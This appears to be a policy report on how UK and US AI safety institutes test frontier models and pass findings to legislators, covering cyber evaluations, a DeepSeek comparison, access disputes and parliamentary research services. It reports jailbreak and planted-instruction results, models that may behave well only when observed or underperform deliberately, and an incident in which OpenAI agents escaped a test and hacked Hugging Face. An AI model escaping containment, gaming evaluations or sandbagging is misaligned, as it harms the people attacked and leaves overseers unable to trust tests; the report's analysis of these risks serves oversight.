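| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
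| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

The intervals for the two versions on The Last Ones overlap across most of their length, but this does not rule out a real difference. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes in twenty attempts between them, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The intervals and the test both assume that the attempts were independent, and they cover only this network, token limit and set-up.

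A legislator may conclude that both versions can carry out the whole attack, because one success is enough to establish that. The figures do not show that the newer version is twice as good, or whether it improved at all. The newer version was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, which suggests real improvement, but three successes in ten attempts would be weak evidence even if the older version had failed ten times out of ten.

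AISI would need more than 40 attempts with each version to distinguish a true rate of 30% from one of 60% with reasonable confidence. Fifty median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy would cost about $8,400, at the $168 a run that AISI reported in December. Limited staff time and having only a few days before a release are therefore probably bigger obstacles than the cost of tokens.

For many policy decisions, the difference between a 30% and a 60% success rate is not very important, because an attacker can try more than once. Ten independent attempts would succeed at least once 97% of the time if each had a 30% chance, and about half the time if each had a 7% chance. Against a real company, though, a failed attempt might alert someone. The important news was that a model could do this at all, and AISI had already reported that in April.

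### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China. The comparison used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies.

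NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. When CAISI used a common technique for getting round a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. It was also 12 times as likely as the American models to follow planted instructions that diverted it from the user's task. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

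The cost comparison was weaker. NIST stated in its summary that DeepSeek's models cost more than comparable American ones, but the supporting figure covers only one American model, which cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies it as GPT-5-mini. MeriTalk incorrectly reported that DeepSeek cost 35% more, when a 35% lower price for the American model means that DeepSeek cost about 54% more.

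MeriTalk also noticed that CAISI had left out Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI that others have found to generate misinformation and hateful language. All four American models came from two companies, so the comparison cannot support claims about American AI in general. Commerce Secretary Lutnick nonetheless said in the announcement that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

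The security findings probably hold despite these objections. The gap between 94% and 8% is too large to depend on which careful American developer CAISI chose, though including Grok might have narrowed it. Lutnick's framing is a reason to read the results closely, but CAISI does not seem to have produced only results he would have liked. Its later evaluation of DeepSeek V4 found that the model cost less than others of similar capability.

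It also helps when a second institute tests the same models. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was about as capable in cybersecurity as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February 2026. It was less capable than newer American models. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. The two institutes agree that Chinese developers are only months behind.

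### What a test cannot show

A model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested. The testers may have set the token limit too low or given the model poor tools, or the model may have failed before it reached the part that mattered, as happened with Cooling Tower. AISI described its Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling". It did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, who might do better with a model than the model would alone. Tests of safeguards have the same problem. In a November 2026 paper, Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests can miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

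A model's success in a simulation does not establish that it would succeed in the real world. The simulated network, Zero Energy, had automated protection on its computers but no security team watching them, no cloud services and no real users. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' standard defences for technical reasons. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. It would therefore also be a mistake for an MP to dismiss the result because it came from a simulation.

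Epoch AI describes an argument by sceptics that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This is fair evidence that a model's ability does not necessarily lead to harm. It is less reassuring about the risk, because developers restrict what their public models will do and attackers may need time to learn how to use them.

The most difficult problem is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. A model that behaves well only when observed would look safer than it is, and one that deliberately underperformed would look less capable. A test can also make a model look less safe than it is, because an agent that treats its surroundings as fictional may do things it would not do if it registered that real people were involved. After the July incident, AISI looked for signs of this in the agents' records. The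 evidence was mixed, and AISI could not be certain when the agents had understood that their actions were real.

This affects some findings more than others. A model that takes over a simulated network has that ability, whether or not it recognised the simulation. But a claim about what a model *tends* to do, such as whether it would deceive its operators, assumes that it behaves the same way outside the test. Legislators should be more cautious about findings on tendencies, especially reassuring ones.

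### The access dispute of 2026

In June 2026 a US executive order asked developers to give the American government early access to their most capable models. On 1 September Anthropic released one such model, Mythos 5.1, to a limited group of approved partners that did not include AISI. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute.

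De Zoete gave AISI's account in its September letter to Liam Byrne, the select committee chair. MPs could see that Anthropic had not singled out Britain, since no foreign organisation had the model, but they did not learn why Anthropic had kept it in the United States. De Zoete added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, and that AISI's relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". Under that wording, AISI could still miss some important models.

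On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share their new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

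It is less clear whether the White House was also behind the decision on Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says the request led Anthropic to withhold the model. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* says only that Anthropic appeared to have followed the request. Bloomberg had reported that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation.

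The American argument was about security. A senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to review new models, and make sure that US systems were secure, before it shared them with partners. If a model can find unknown weaknesses in software, whoever has it first can repair their own systems first, and every additional copy is another that someone could steal or misuse. AISI's incident in July gives this argument some force, because it showed that a government tester could lose control of what a model did. (OpenAI and Anthropic had incidents of their own, so keeping models in America would not remove the risk.)

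British officials played down the effect on AISI, but there is reason for concern. The UK has no frontier developer and bases much of its AI policy on what AISI learns from early access. British companies and public services will face attackers who use these models, and AISI can't warn them about a model it hasn't seen. UK government officials told the Financial Times that the Mythos 5.1 decision pointed to a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

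The security argument supports the US going first better than it supports excluding AISI. The American official said that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". But AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release, so a US review, if there was one, did not prevent AISI from testing it too. A delay of a few days would do little harm to AISI's work. If the US review lasted until release, AISI would lose its chance to find problems while the developer could still fix them easily.

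The dispute also overlapped with AISI's own pause, so even with access to Mythos 5.1 in September, AISI might not have been able to run its most dangerous cyber tests on the model until October.

In October The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position after lobbying by Narayan, the AI minister. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that, in the speech announcing the new tests, he gave some of the credit to a recent summit with King Charles III that had brought ministers and technology executives together. The two institutes appear to have kept working together, since AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, identifies CAISI by its new name as one of AISI's partners.

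Narayan's announcement was weaker evidence than the headlines suggested. He named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The Indian Express pointed out that ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely, so it was hard to say what access they had recovered.

The Zero Energy tests are better evidence, at least for OpenAI. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards disabled, which almost certainly required the company's cooperation. The tests covered only OpenAI's models, so they do not show whether Anthropic has resumed giving AISI its newest models. AISI plans to run Zero Energy on other companies' models next.

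## How the institutes' findings reach legislators

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its Zero Energy results on its own website, where any MP could read them. Much of what AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, know reaches legislators less directly, because neither works for a legislature. AISI says part of its job is to inform policymakers across the UK and allied governments. CAISI answers to NIST and, above it, to the Commerce Department and the president.

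Findings can still reach a legislator by several routes, and the executive has some control over all of them:

| Route | Who controls the content | Who controls the timing |
|---|---|---|
| Published report | The institute, if the executive lets it publish | The institute and the executive |
| Minister's answer to a written question (UK) | The minister | The minister, though the House expects a prompt reply |
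| Letter to a committee (UK) | The minister or the institute | The writer, though a chair can set a deadline |
| Oral evidence (UK) | The committee picks the questions; officials answer on ministers' behalf | The committee, if witnesses agree to a date |
| Private briefing | The institute and its department | The institute and its department |
| Agency testimony (US) | The agency drafts it and the White House budget office clears it; members pick the questions | The committee sets the hearing date |
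| Report required by Congress (US) | Congress sets the subject; the agency writes it | Congress sets a deadline, which an agency may miss |

### Published reports

A published report gives government and opposition members the same information at the same time, but the executive can decide whether there is a report. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* presents the government as the publisher of AISI's survey of what frontier models can and cannot do. It describes the survey as a shared evidence base for "government, industry and researchers", a list that does not include Parliament. The government expects to use the survey in policy decisions and in its work with developers. MPs can download it like anyone else, but they had no formal part in choosing what it covers.

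In June 2026, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, which left members of Congress with even less to read. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that the White House also did not plan to release the details of a framework for assessing the cybersecurity risks of frontier models, which it had discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic. The framework asks developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release.

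Critics contrasted this with drug approval and car safety, where governments do not use secret tests. Semafor's columnist thought that the government had little to hide yet, because the science of testing is so immature, and that it had good reason to keep some cyber knowledge to itself. Even if both points are true, a member of Congress who hears that a model passed still needs to know what the test covered. If the method is immature, that is one of the most useful things the member could learn. Where security requires keeping details from the public, the administration could still explain them to the relevant committees in a classified session.

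### Questions and letters to ministers

Any MP can put a written question to a minister. Under a House of Commons resolution of March 1997, ministers should be as open as possible with Parliament and refuse information only when disclosure would not be in the public interest. In practice, they still have a lot of room to choose what to include in an answer. When an MP asked in 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the government wrote about other regulators and did not mention AISI.

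Spoken questions can produce even less information. In September 2026 Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, asked Burnham in the Commons about a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security but said it could also help keep the country safer, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. He invited members of all parties to join the government's discussions about AI. A Cabinet Office spokesperson was more specific, telling reporters that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra the week before, ahead of its public release, but this did not settle whether the report about Anthropic was right. De Zoete's letter to Byrne that month gave MPs more information than either answer, explaining that no foreign organisation had the model.

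Committee chairs often learn more by letter, because they can ask several connected questions and publish the replies. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan about an incident in July. OpenAI's agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked what the incident meant for the UK, whether the rules on reporting such incidents were adequate, how confident the government was in developers' own pre-release tests, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

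AISI's staff test unreleased models, so they could probably judge developers' tests better than anyone else in government. But Onwurah addressed her questions to the minister, who could decide how much of AISI's view to pass on. A chair can't make a minister give a good answer, but she asked for a reply by 18 September and said she intended to publish it, which would let everyone judge its quality.

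Ministers also send Parliament information unprompted. In February 2025, Peter Kyle wrote to Onwurah to explain AISI's new name and said he would put a copy of the letter in the libraries of both Houses. A written statement on the UK Parliament website uses much of the same wording. Members could therefore find the minister's account easily, but neither document gave them anything to check it against.

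### Why officials speak for ministers

AISI's scientists are civil servants, so government guidance limits what they can tell a select committee. The Cabinet Office's *Giving Evidence to Select Committees* (2014) is the current version of the Osmotherly Rules, named after the official who wrote an early one. Its central principle is that civil servants give evidence "on behalf of their Ministers and under their directions".

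Under the rules, ministers decide which officials will represent them. If a committee asks for a particular person, ministers should normally agree, but they can propose someone else or come themselves. Officials should be as helpful as they can about facts and explain government policy, but they should leave it to ministers to argue whether the policy is right. They generally keep their advice to ministers confidential.

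Parliament has never approved the Osmotherly Rules, and select committees don't accept that this government guidance limits their formal power to send for people and papers. But to enforce an order against a minister, a committee has to go to the whole House, where the government usually has a majority, so committees mostly negotiate.

The division between fact and policy is harder to apply to AI than it sounds. An AISI researcher could tell MPs how many times a model completed a simulated attack and how uncertain the result was. But the researcher would have to be careful if asked whether voluntary testing is enough, even though the answer depends heavily on technical facts, such as whether AISI gets models early enough for developers to fix the problems it finds. A cautious researcher might leave out those facts along with their opinion.

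Ministers can talk freely about policy, but they may not know the technical details or may prefer to talk about something else. On 8 July 2026 Narayan and two other ministers appeared before what was then the Business and Trade Committee. Byrne asked how Britain could reduce its dependence on the United States, which he said had delayed British access to particular advanced models in recent weeks. Narayan gave a long answer about computer chips, recorded in the committee's transcript, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). He said he had negotiated for 100,000 processors to come to the UK, he was looking for more suppliers, and Britain should design some chips itself.

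That was a reasonable reply to a question about dependence, but it did not tell the committee which models had arrived late or what AISI had been unable to test. AISI would have been the obvious body to ask, but Byrne's next question was about the wider relationship with the United States.

### The committee's attempt to meet AISI

The committee was close to finishing its inquiry into AI and the workforce when it requested a meeting with AISI in July. Byrne had already introduced the three ministers as the final panel. In a letter to de Zoete dated 7 September, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained that the request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI had replied by then, but it offered a date in the autumn recess for party conferences, when members would be away.

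Byrne wrote that the meeting was central to the evidence the committee needed to finish its inquiry. "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament," he added. He asked for a reply by 15 September and a meeting date in a week when Parliament was sitting, and he copied the letter to Narayan.

At least some of the delay has innocent explanations. Burnham became prime minister in July, Parliament was in recess for much of the summer, and from 28 July AISI was dealing with the incident in its own tests. But that incident gave MPs a stronger reason to meet AISI. On the day Byrne sent his letter, Narayan told the House in a written statement about the summer's incidents and named AISI among the organisations involved. MPs were learning about AISI's work from a minister while one of their committees was still trying to arrange a meeting with it.

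It may also have been unclear which committee AISI should deal with. Byrne and Onwurah both addressed Narayan as a minister in the Cabinet Office and in a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. By October Byrne's committee had taken the same name as the department, though Onwurah's committee had been asking about AI safety too. (The AISI web page that still names the old science department is therefore probably out of date.)

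AISI gave public evidence to Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 13 October. The committee first heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, who also described how they worked with AISI. AISI appeared last, on a panel with senior government officials, so members could ask it about what the companies had just said. They could not have done this with a published report.

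The committee described this session as the start of a new inquiry and did not mention the meeting it had wanted for the old one. The two may have been quite different, since Byrne's letter asked for time to "meet with" AISI and did not specify a public hearing. In a private briefing, officials can discuss security weaknesses and material that companies gave them in confidence, and members can admit what they don't understand. But the committee may be unable to quote what it hears, and outside experts have no chance to correct it.

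About three months passed between the committee's request and AISI's public evidence. In that time, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, and AISI paused and then resumed its most dangerous cyber tests. Because of the delay, which would hardly matter in an inquiry into pensions, MPs missed most of a dispute over AISI's access to new models while it was happening. This is only one case, from an unusual summer. AISI was not refusing to deal with Parliament, since by mid-October its director had written to Byrne and it had answered questions in public.

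### The letter to the Prime Minister

AISI's warning about the pace of AI development reached MPs much faster. Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on Saturday 28 November. AISI's letter to him is dated Sunday, and he quoted it to the Liaison Committee on Monday.

Byrne, who sits on that committee, had asked about companies that were using AI to improve AI without people closely involved. According to the transcript Byrne posted that evening in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham replied by reading two passages from AISI. In the first, AISI wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, that there was evidence this was speeding up development, and that how far it would go was "highly uncertain". In the second, AISI concluded that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

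PoliticsHome's *Andy Burnham Warns AI Could Grow Faster Than We Can Control It* (2026) appeared at 14:58. The Prime Minister's office published the four-page letter at 15:24, according to the government's page for the AI Security Institute letter. Journalists were therefore reporting the warning 26 minutes before MPs could read the evidence for it. At 19:49 the office also published Burnham's letter to the Liaison Committee, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026).

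#### What AISI claimed

The two passages left out most of AISI's argument, which Inc. Russia, a business magazine, summarised more fully. AISI drew on three years of its own research and on information from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent organisations. In August, Anthropic's Claude models, under human supervision, did most of the work in 26% of the company's research tasks, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher was directing almost six eight-hour days of work by AI agents every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic had not yet seen AI develop a new model entirely by itself.

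AISI was concerned about what happens well before that point. If AI systems produce more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check them, and mistakes those systems miss could carry over into the next generation of models. Companies also use their most capable models internally for months before release and may never release some, so governments could learn very late what these models can do.

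The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes AISI's view that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which relays a Politico report, adds that signs of AI improving itself without people may appear only after the process has begun. This claim supports acting before the evidence is complete, but it is hard to test because the absence of such signs would not count against it.

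#### How uncertain AISI was

AISI was "highly uncertain" about its conclusion. According to Inc. Russia, AISI acknowledged that it did not know when development would speed up or by how much. Shortages of computing power and new training data could slow progress, as could AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. AISI also acknowledged that many of its figures came from developers' internal assessments.

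The last of these caveats is especially important for legislators. Burnham told MPs what AISI had told him, and AISI had based part of this on what companies said about themselves. The figures also measure how much companies use AI in research. They don't directly measure how much faster the research is going, because six days' worth of agents' work could include a lot that researchers throw away. The steep increases both companies reported within a year are still striking, but an MP would need other evidence to know how much difference they made.

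The word "could" is also vague. An MP might take it to mean a 5% chance or a 50% chance, and would plan differently for each. AISI may have had good reasons not to put a number on something so uncertain, but members could still have asked its directors for a rough range, or what results would make the directors more or less worried.

#### What changed on the way

Burnham read out AISI's expression of uncertainty both times. Between the two passages, he added his own comment that the prospect of AI improving itself without people appeared to have "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times, which carried a Reuters report, attributed those words to AISI's letter. Its readers would have thought the government's technical experts had said this, but in Byrne's transcript it is the Prime Minister's interpretation.

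A smaller change also altered the meaning. In Byrne's transcript, AISI refers to evidence that the use of AI "is accelerating development", meaning that AI research is speeding up. LBC quoted Burnham as saying that this was "an accelerating development", which means only that the practice is spreading. Byrne's version is probably right, since it fits the rest of AISI's argument better. ITPro repeated AISI's conclusion but left out the words "highly uncertain". A member who relied on news reports could therefore have read a more confident claim than AISI made, or a different one.

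#### What MPs could do with it

Burnham had asked AISI to publish the letter that afternoon, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The same statement set out four principles for an international agreement, which Burnham wanted to call the Manchester Compact, and announced a new Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. MPs therefore received the warning and the government's response together, with no time to decide first what response they wanted.

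Members could not question Burnham about the evidence because they had heard only two passages. Byrne based his next question on something he already knew. He said Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an outside evaluator had published about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe, and asked whether the companies would really accept Burnham's principles. Burnham replied that he had spoken directly to leading companies, including Anthropic, and that even they were becoming worried. Members had no way to check what the companies had told him.

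The published letter gave legislators more to ask about. A committee could call de Zoete and Burnikell, the directors who signed it, and ask which of the companies' figures AISI had checked. It could also ask the companies for the underlying data, or ask independent researchers whether the letter's conclusion follows. Under the Osmotherly Rules, the directors could explain what they had published but probably not what else they had told the Prime Minister.

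This was still better than MPs usually get, since most official advice to a prime minister stays private. But it depended on Burnham choosing to mention the letter, which helped his case for an international agreement. A prime minister who received a less convenient warning would have had no legal duty to mention it.

### How CAISI's findings reach Congress

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, must clear a US agency's testimony before the agency sends it to Congress. OMB's Circular A-19, *Legislative Coordination and Clearance* (1979), describes the procedure. The agency sends OMB a draft, and OMB circulates it to other agencies with an interest in the subject. OMB then checks the draft against the president's programme, resolves disagreements and clears the text.

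A CAISI witness would therefore need the Commerce Department and OMB to approve a written statement. Congress has exempted some independent agencies, mainly financial regulators, but NIST is not one of them. The circular also covers legislative proposals in agency reports, so CAISI would need clearance to ask for stronger powers in a report to Congress.

The British and American rules have a similar purpose, but the Osmotherly Rules apply to everything an official says to a committee, while American clearance is strictest for the prepared text. Members of Congress can then ask a witness about anything, though a witness who contradicts the administration takes a professional risk. Federal law also protects individual employees' right to give information to Congress, so a CAISI scientist who thought a finding had been dropped could lawfully tell a committee about it, subject to the rules on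 classified and confidential material.

In the summer of 2026, members of Congress seem to have discussed CAISI itself more than its findings. Press accounts of the House Science Committee's June meeting and July hearing focus on its budget, staff and legal status. Michael Kratsios, an official who works for the president, explained its needs in July.

CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek with American models was better suited to use in Congress, because it was public and gave simple figures on a subject that both parties care about. H.R. 9363, Obernolte's bill, would have CAISI evaluate foreign AI systems, as it did with DeepSeek. But the administration had already given CAISI that task in 2025, before the comparison appeared, so the bill may just describe work CAISI was already doing, and the overlap doesn't prove that the finding influenced it.

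In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation and allied advocacy groups told Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what the companies' models could do (ARI, 2026). Their letter called for binding standards and compulsory independent audits. The groups were campaigning for new rules and overstated the problem, since developers publish safety documents and AISI publishes detailed results. But CAISI was unable to publish, so a senator who wanted a government assessment of the newest American models had to read one from the British government.

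### What the bills would add

H.R. 9363 would require the centre to report to Congress every year. Members would get a regular account that no official could cancel at will, and a reason to call the director to explain it. But a yearly report would be slow. At the recent pace, the top model would change about seven times between reports.

Under the Senate's S. 3952, Congress would see only aggregated information from companies. This might encourage developers to share more, since competitors could not learn their secrets from a hearing. But a legislator could not tell from an average across several companies which one had a problem.

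Obernolte and Trahan have also introduced the FRONTIER Act, which focuses on what companies must disclose. According to *AI #179 Part 2*, a newsletter by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, it covers published safety frameworks, reports on individual models, the risks of models used internally, and incidents. Companies could redact some of this. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would enforce the law, with no role for CAISI.

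Mowshowitz had not yet studied the bill in detail, so his account may be wrong on particular points. If it is right, the rules on internal use would help with one of AISI's main worries, that governments find out about unreleased models too late. Legislators would get many more documents from companies but would still need someone to test whether they were accurate, and the bill would not give CAISI the power to require such testing.

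### How legislators used what they learned

The clearest case of instrumental use is still the select committee's November report, which recommended a new regulator about five weeks after AISI gave evidence. Whistleblowers, companies and other officials also appeared at that session, so it is hard to say how much AISI's evidence contributed. H.R. 9363 is a more unusual example, because its sponsors were responding to how officials had treated CAISI's findings rather than to the findings themselves. After a summer in which CAISI's tests of Mythos had little influence on the White House, they wanted the centre's director to be able to send assessments directly to the National Security Council.

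Onwurah's letter looks more like conceptual use, though its evidence came from an incident at OpenAI, not from AISI. She used the incident to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough, a broader question than what had gone wrong in one test. AISI's letter could have had a similar effect on other members of the Liaison Committee, who mostly chair committees on subjects such as health or defence. It probably didn't change Byrne's mind, because he had raised the risk of losing control before Burnham began to read.

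Burnham's use of the letter was mainly symbolic, and so was some of the response. Byrne told Burnham that his principles echoed many of those in the committee's report, and repeated this when he posted the transcript. Byrne was using the Prime Minister's speech to support a position his committee had already taken. That could still matter in practice, because the government will find it harder to reject the committee's recommendations after the committee's chair has publicly pointed out how much the two agree.

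## How the UK Parliament's science office works

MPs who want help with AISI's findings can ask Parliament's own researchers instead of the government. Those at POST specialise in subjects where the research is new or complicated. They interview experts and summarise published research for members who have little time.

POST began outside Parliament as a charity funded by learned societies and scientific foundations. The two Houses took over its funding in 1992 and made the office permanent in 2000, according to the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* from EPTA, a network of parliamentary technology assessment (TA) offices, most of them European. Parliament therefore had about a decade to judge POST's work before committing to it.

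### Staff and board

POST has 13 permanent staff. According to Bennett, eight do research and three connect Parliament with academics. The researchers cover all of science and social science in four groups, one of which handles both digital technology and the physical sciences. If each group has two researchers, the two who cover AI also cover subjects such as quantum computing and 6G, while AISI has roughly 100 people working on AI alone.

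POST can still produce about 30 major briefings a year because most of the expertise comes from outside. About 30 doctoral students a year each spend three months at POST, paid by outside research bodies. They add the equivalent of seven or eight full-time researchers, which nearly doubles the research staff. POST and the public funding body UK Research and Innovation also place eight academics in Parliament for three days a week. Each covers a policy area, and Varuna De Silva covers AI and digital technology.

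POST's *About our board* lists five MPs (three Labour, one Conservative and one Liberal Democrat) and four peers. They sit with senior parliamentary officials and experts nominated by the national academies. The board meets every quarter to advise on topics. Three of the five MPs also belong to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, including its chair, Chi Onwurah, so the committee can easily suggest work on AI.

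### From proposal to POSTnote

POST's main product is the POSTnote, a short review of the evidence on one subject. Members, their staff and committee teams can all suggest topics, and POST's staff and board add their own. POST asks Parliament's other research teams whether a proposal would duplicate their work, then ranks the proposals by four criteria:

- **Usefulness:** how far the briefing would help members to scrutinise the government, represent constituents and make laws.
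- **Timing:** whether it would come out ahead of an important development.
- **Added value:** whether the topic suits POST's approach, for example because it is complex.
- **Overlap:** whether the parliamentary libraries have published something similar or plan to.

A proposal on government testing of frontier models would probably do well on usefulness and added value. Timing would be harder to judge, because POST would have to guess what Parliament will be debating about AI six months later.

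The board discusses the shortlist, and POST announces the projects it has agreed. It then opens a public call for contributors, which it sends to every university in the UK. Experts fill in an online form with a strict word limit. For most projects, a doctoral student (called a POST fellow) then does much of the research and writing under a permanent member of staff:

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
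| Six to eight weeks | The call for contributors is open |
| Weeks 1–3 of the fellowship | The fellow and supervisor settle the scope and review the literature |
| Weeks 2–5 | The fellow interviews up to 15 people |
| By week 8 | The fellow and supervisor finish a first draft |
| By week 10 | Two parliamentary researchers have checked the draft, and it goes to outside reviewers for ten working days |
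| Week 13 | The head of POST and a professional editor review the final version |

The literature review, which isn't meant to be exhaustive, gives the fellow a basic understanding of the subject and a list of people to interview. These may include academics, companies, campaigners, civil servants and members. If 15 interviews would be too few, the fellow brings similar people together in roundtables.

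A finished POSTnote can be at most 3,600 words, not counting the summary, headings, tables and charts. POST's guidance suggests spending 600 words on what the government and opposition parties propose and 2,100 on the main issues. A POSTnote on frontier AI would have to cover misuse, loss of control, testing and regulation in about 2,100 words, so it would have to omit most of the detail about how tests were run. Many members will read only the summary, so it has to make sense on its own.

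The outside reviewers include POST's board, contributors named in the briefing, academics, and the relevant government department or regulator. Review lets a department correct mistakes, but the department also sees the briefing before most MPs do and has two weeks to object. POST asks all reviewers to comment only on accuracy, impartiality and focus.

If the call closes before the fellowship starts, the two together take 19 to 21 weeks. A member who suggests a topic just after a board meeting could wait almost three months for the next meeting, and nearly eight months in total for the briefing.

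### Quicker help

POST also writes Rapid Responses, which its *Latest research* describes as short articles on fast-moving areas of research. *Are you making the most of POST?*, a W4MP guide for MPs' staff, says they come out within weeks of an important development. They use only part of the POSTnote method. Of the 15 briefings POST published between 11 May and 16 July 2026, nine were Rapid Responses and six were POSTnotes.

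Members and their staff can also ask POST confidential questions, but only about its recent briefings. They might ask about a technical point or who contributed. Committee teams use the service to plan inquiries and find witnesses. Only a defined group of parliamentary colleagues sees the questions, so an MP can admit to not understanding something without political opponents finding out.

For anything else, POST sends members to the House of Commons and House of Lords libraries, which have far more capacity for general questions. The Commons Library answers thousands of confidential questions a year. It also briefs MPs on bills and debates and helps them with constituents' problems. Its *Editorial policy* lists parliamentary business, MPs' questions and topical issues among the reasons for publishing a briefing.

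Select committee staff have a different job, because a committee has to reach conclusions. They help the committee choose witnesses, question them and write a report with recommendations, to which the government must respond. POST's *Editorial policy* states that the office primarily supports these committees, and the staff often draw on its briefings.

POST's most useful service on a subject that moves as fast as frontier AI may be finding experts. Bennett counts more than 200 occasions in the first half of 2025 when POST helped members or parliamentary teams get outside expertise. An academic can discuss last week's test results with a committee, whereas a POSTnote about them would take months. While Liam Byrne's committee was waiting to meet AISI in the summer of 2026, POST could have found researchers to explain the results AISI had published, though they could not have told the committee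 what AISI had kept private.

POST is trying to speed up its written work as well. It and the Commons Library are developing a standard way to write short evidence reviews with outside experts. POST is also experimenting with AI tools that summarise interview notes and long briefings.

### Why members of rival parties can use it

Ouimet and colleagues found in their review that legislators are more likely to use evidence when they know and trust whoever provides it. POST's staff are parliamentary officials, so ministers do not employ them or choose their topics. Outsiders sometimes confuse Parliament's researchers with the government's. For example, the law firm RPC's *UK government publishes research briefing into labelling of GenAI content* (2026) attributes a Commons Library briefing to the government, although the Library works for Parliament.

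POST also mostly reports other people's research. It gives references and, with their permission, lists its main contributors, so a sceptical member can check the evidence and see whom POST consulted. This helps with AI, where many of the experts work for companies with money at stake. The POSTnote on the policy implications of AI lists 19 contributors. Two worked for Google or Google DeepMind, and one of them also reviewed the draft. None worked for another frontier developer. The others included academics and contributors from a trade union body and campaign groups.

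POST gives no conclusions or recommendations of its own. A POSTnote can end with a table of "policy considerations", but this lists only the main factors to weigh when developing or judging a policy.

This restraint makes POST less helpful on questions where experts disagree. The key points of the POSTnote on AI policy mention that "some stakeholders" thought new legislation might be necessary, including bans on certain uses of AI. A member who read only those points would not know how many thought so or how good their arguments were. Experts on frontier AI disagree about both what the evidence means and what to do. A fair list of their views helps, but the member still has to decide which to believe.

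### How much difference it makes

Bennett counted 54 parliamentary debates, committee reports and library briefings that cited POST's research between January and July 2025. The true number of uses is higher, because several citations in one debate count only once, as when three members cited POST in a July debate on generative AI in schools. Members also use briefings without citing them, especially in private meetings.

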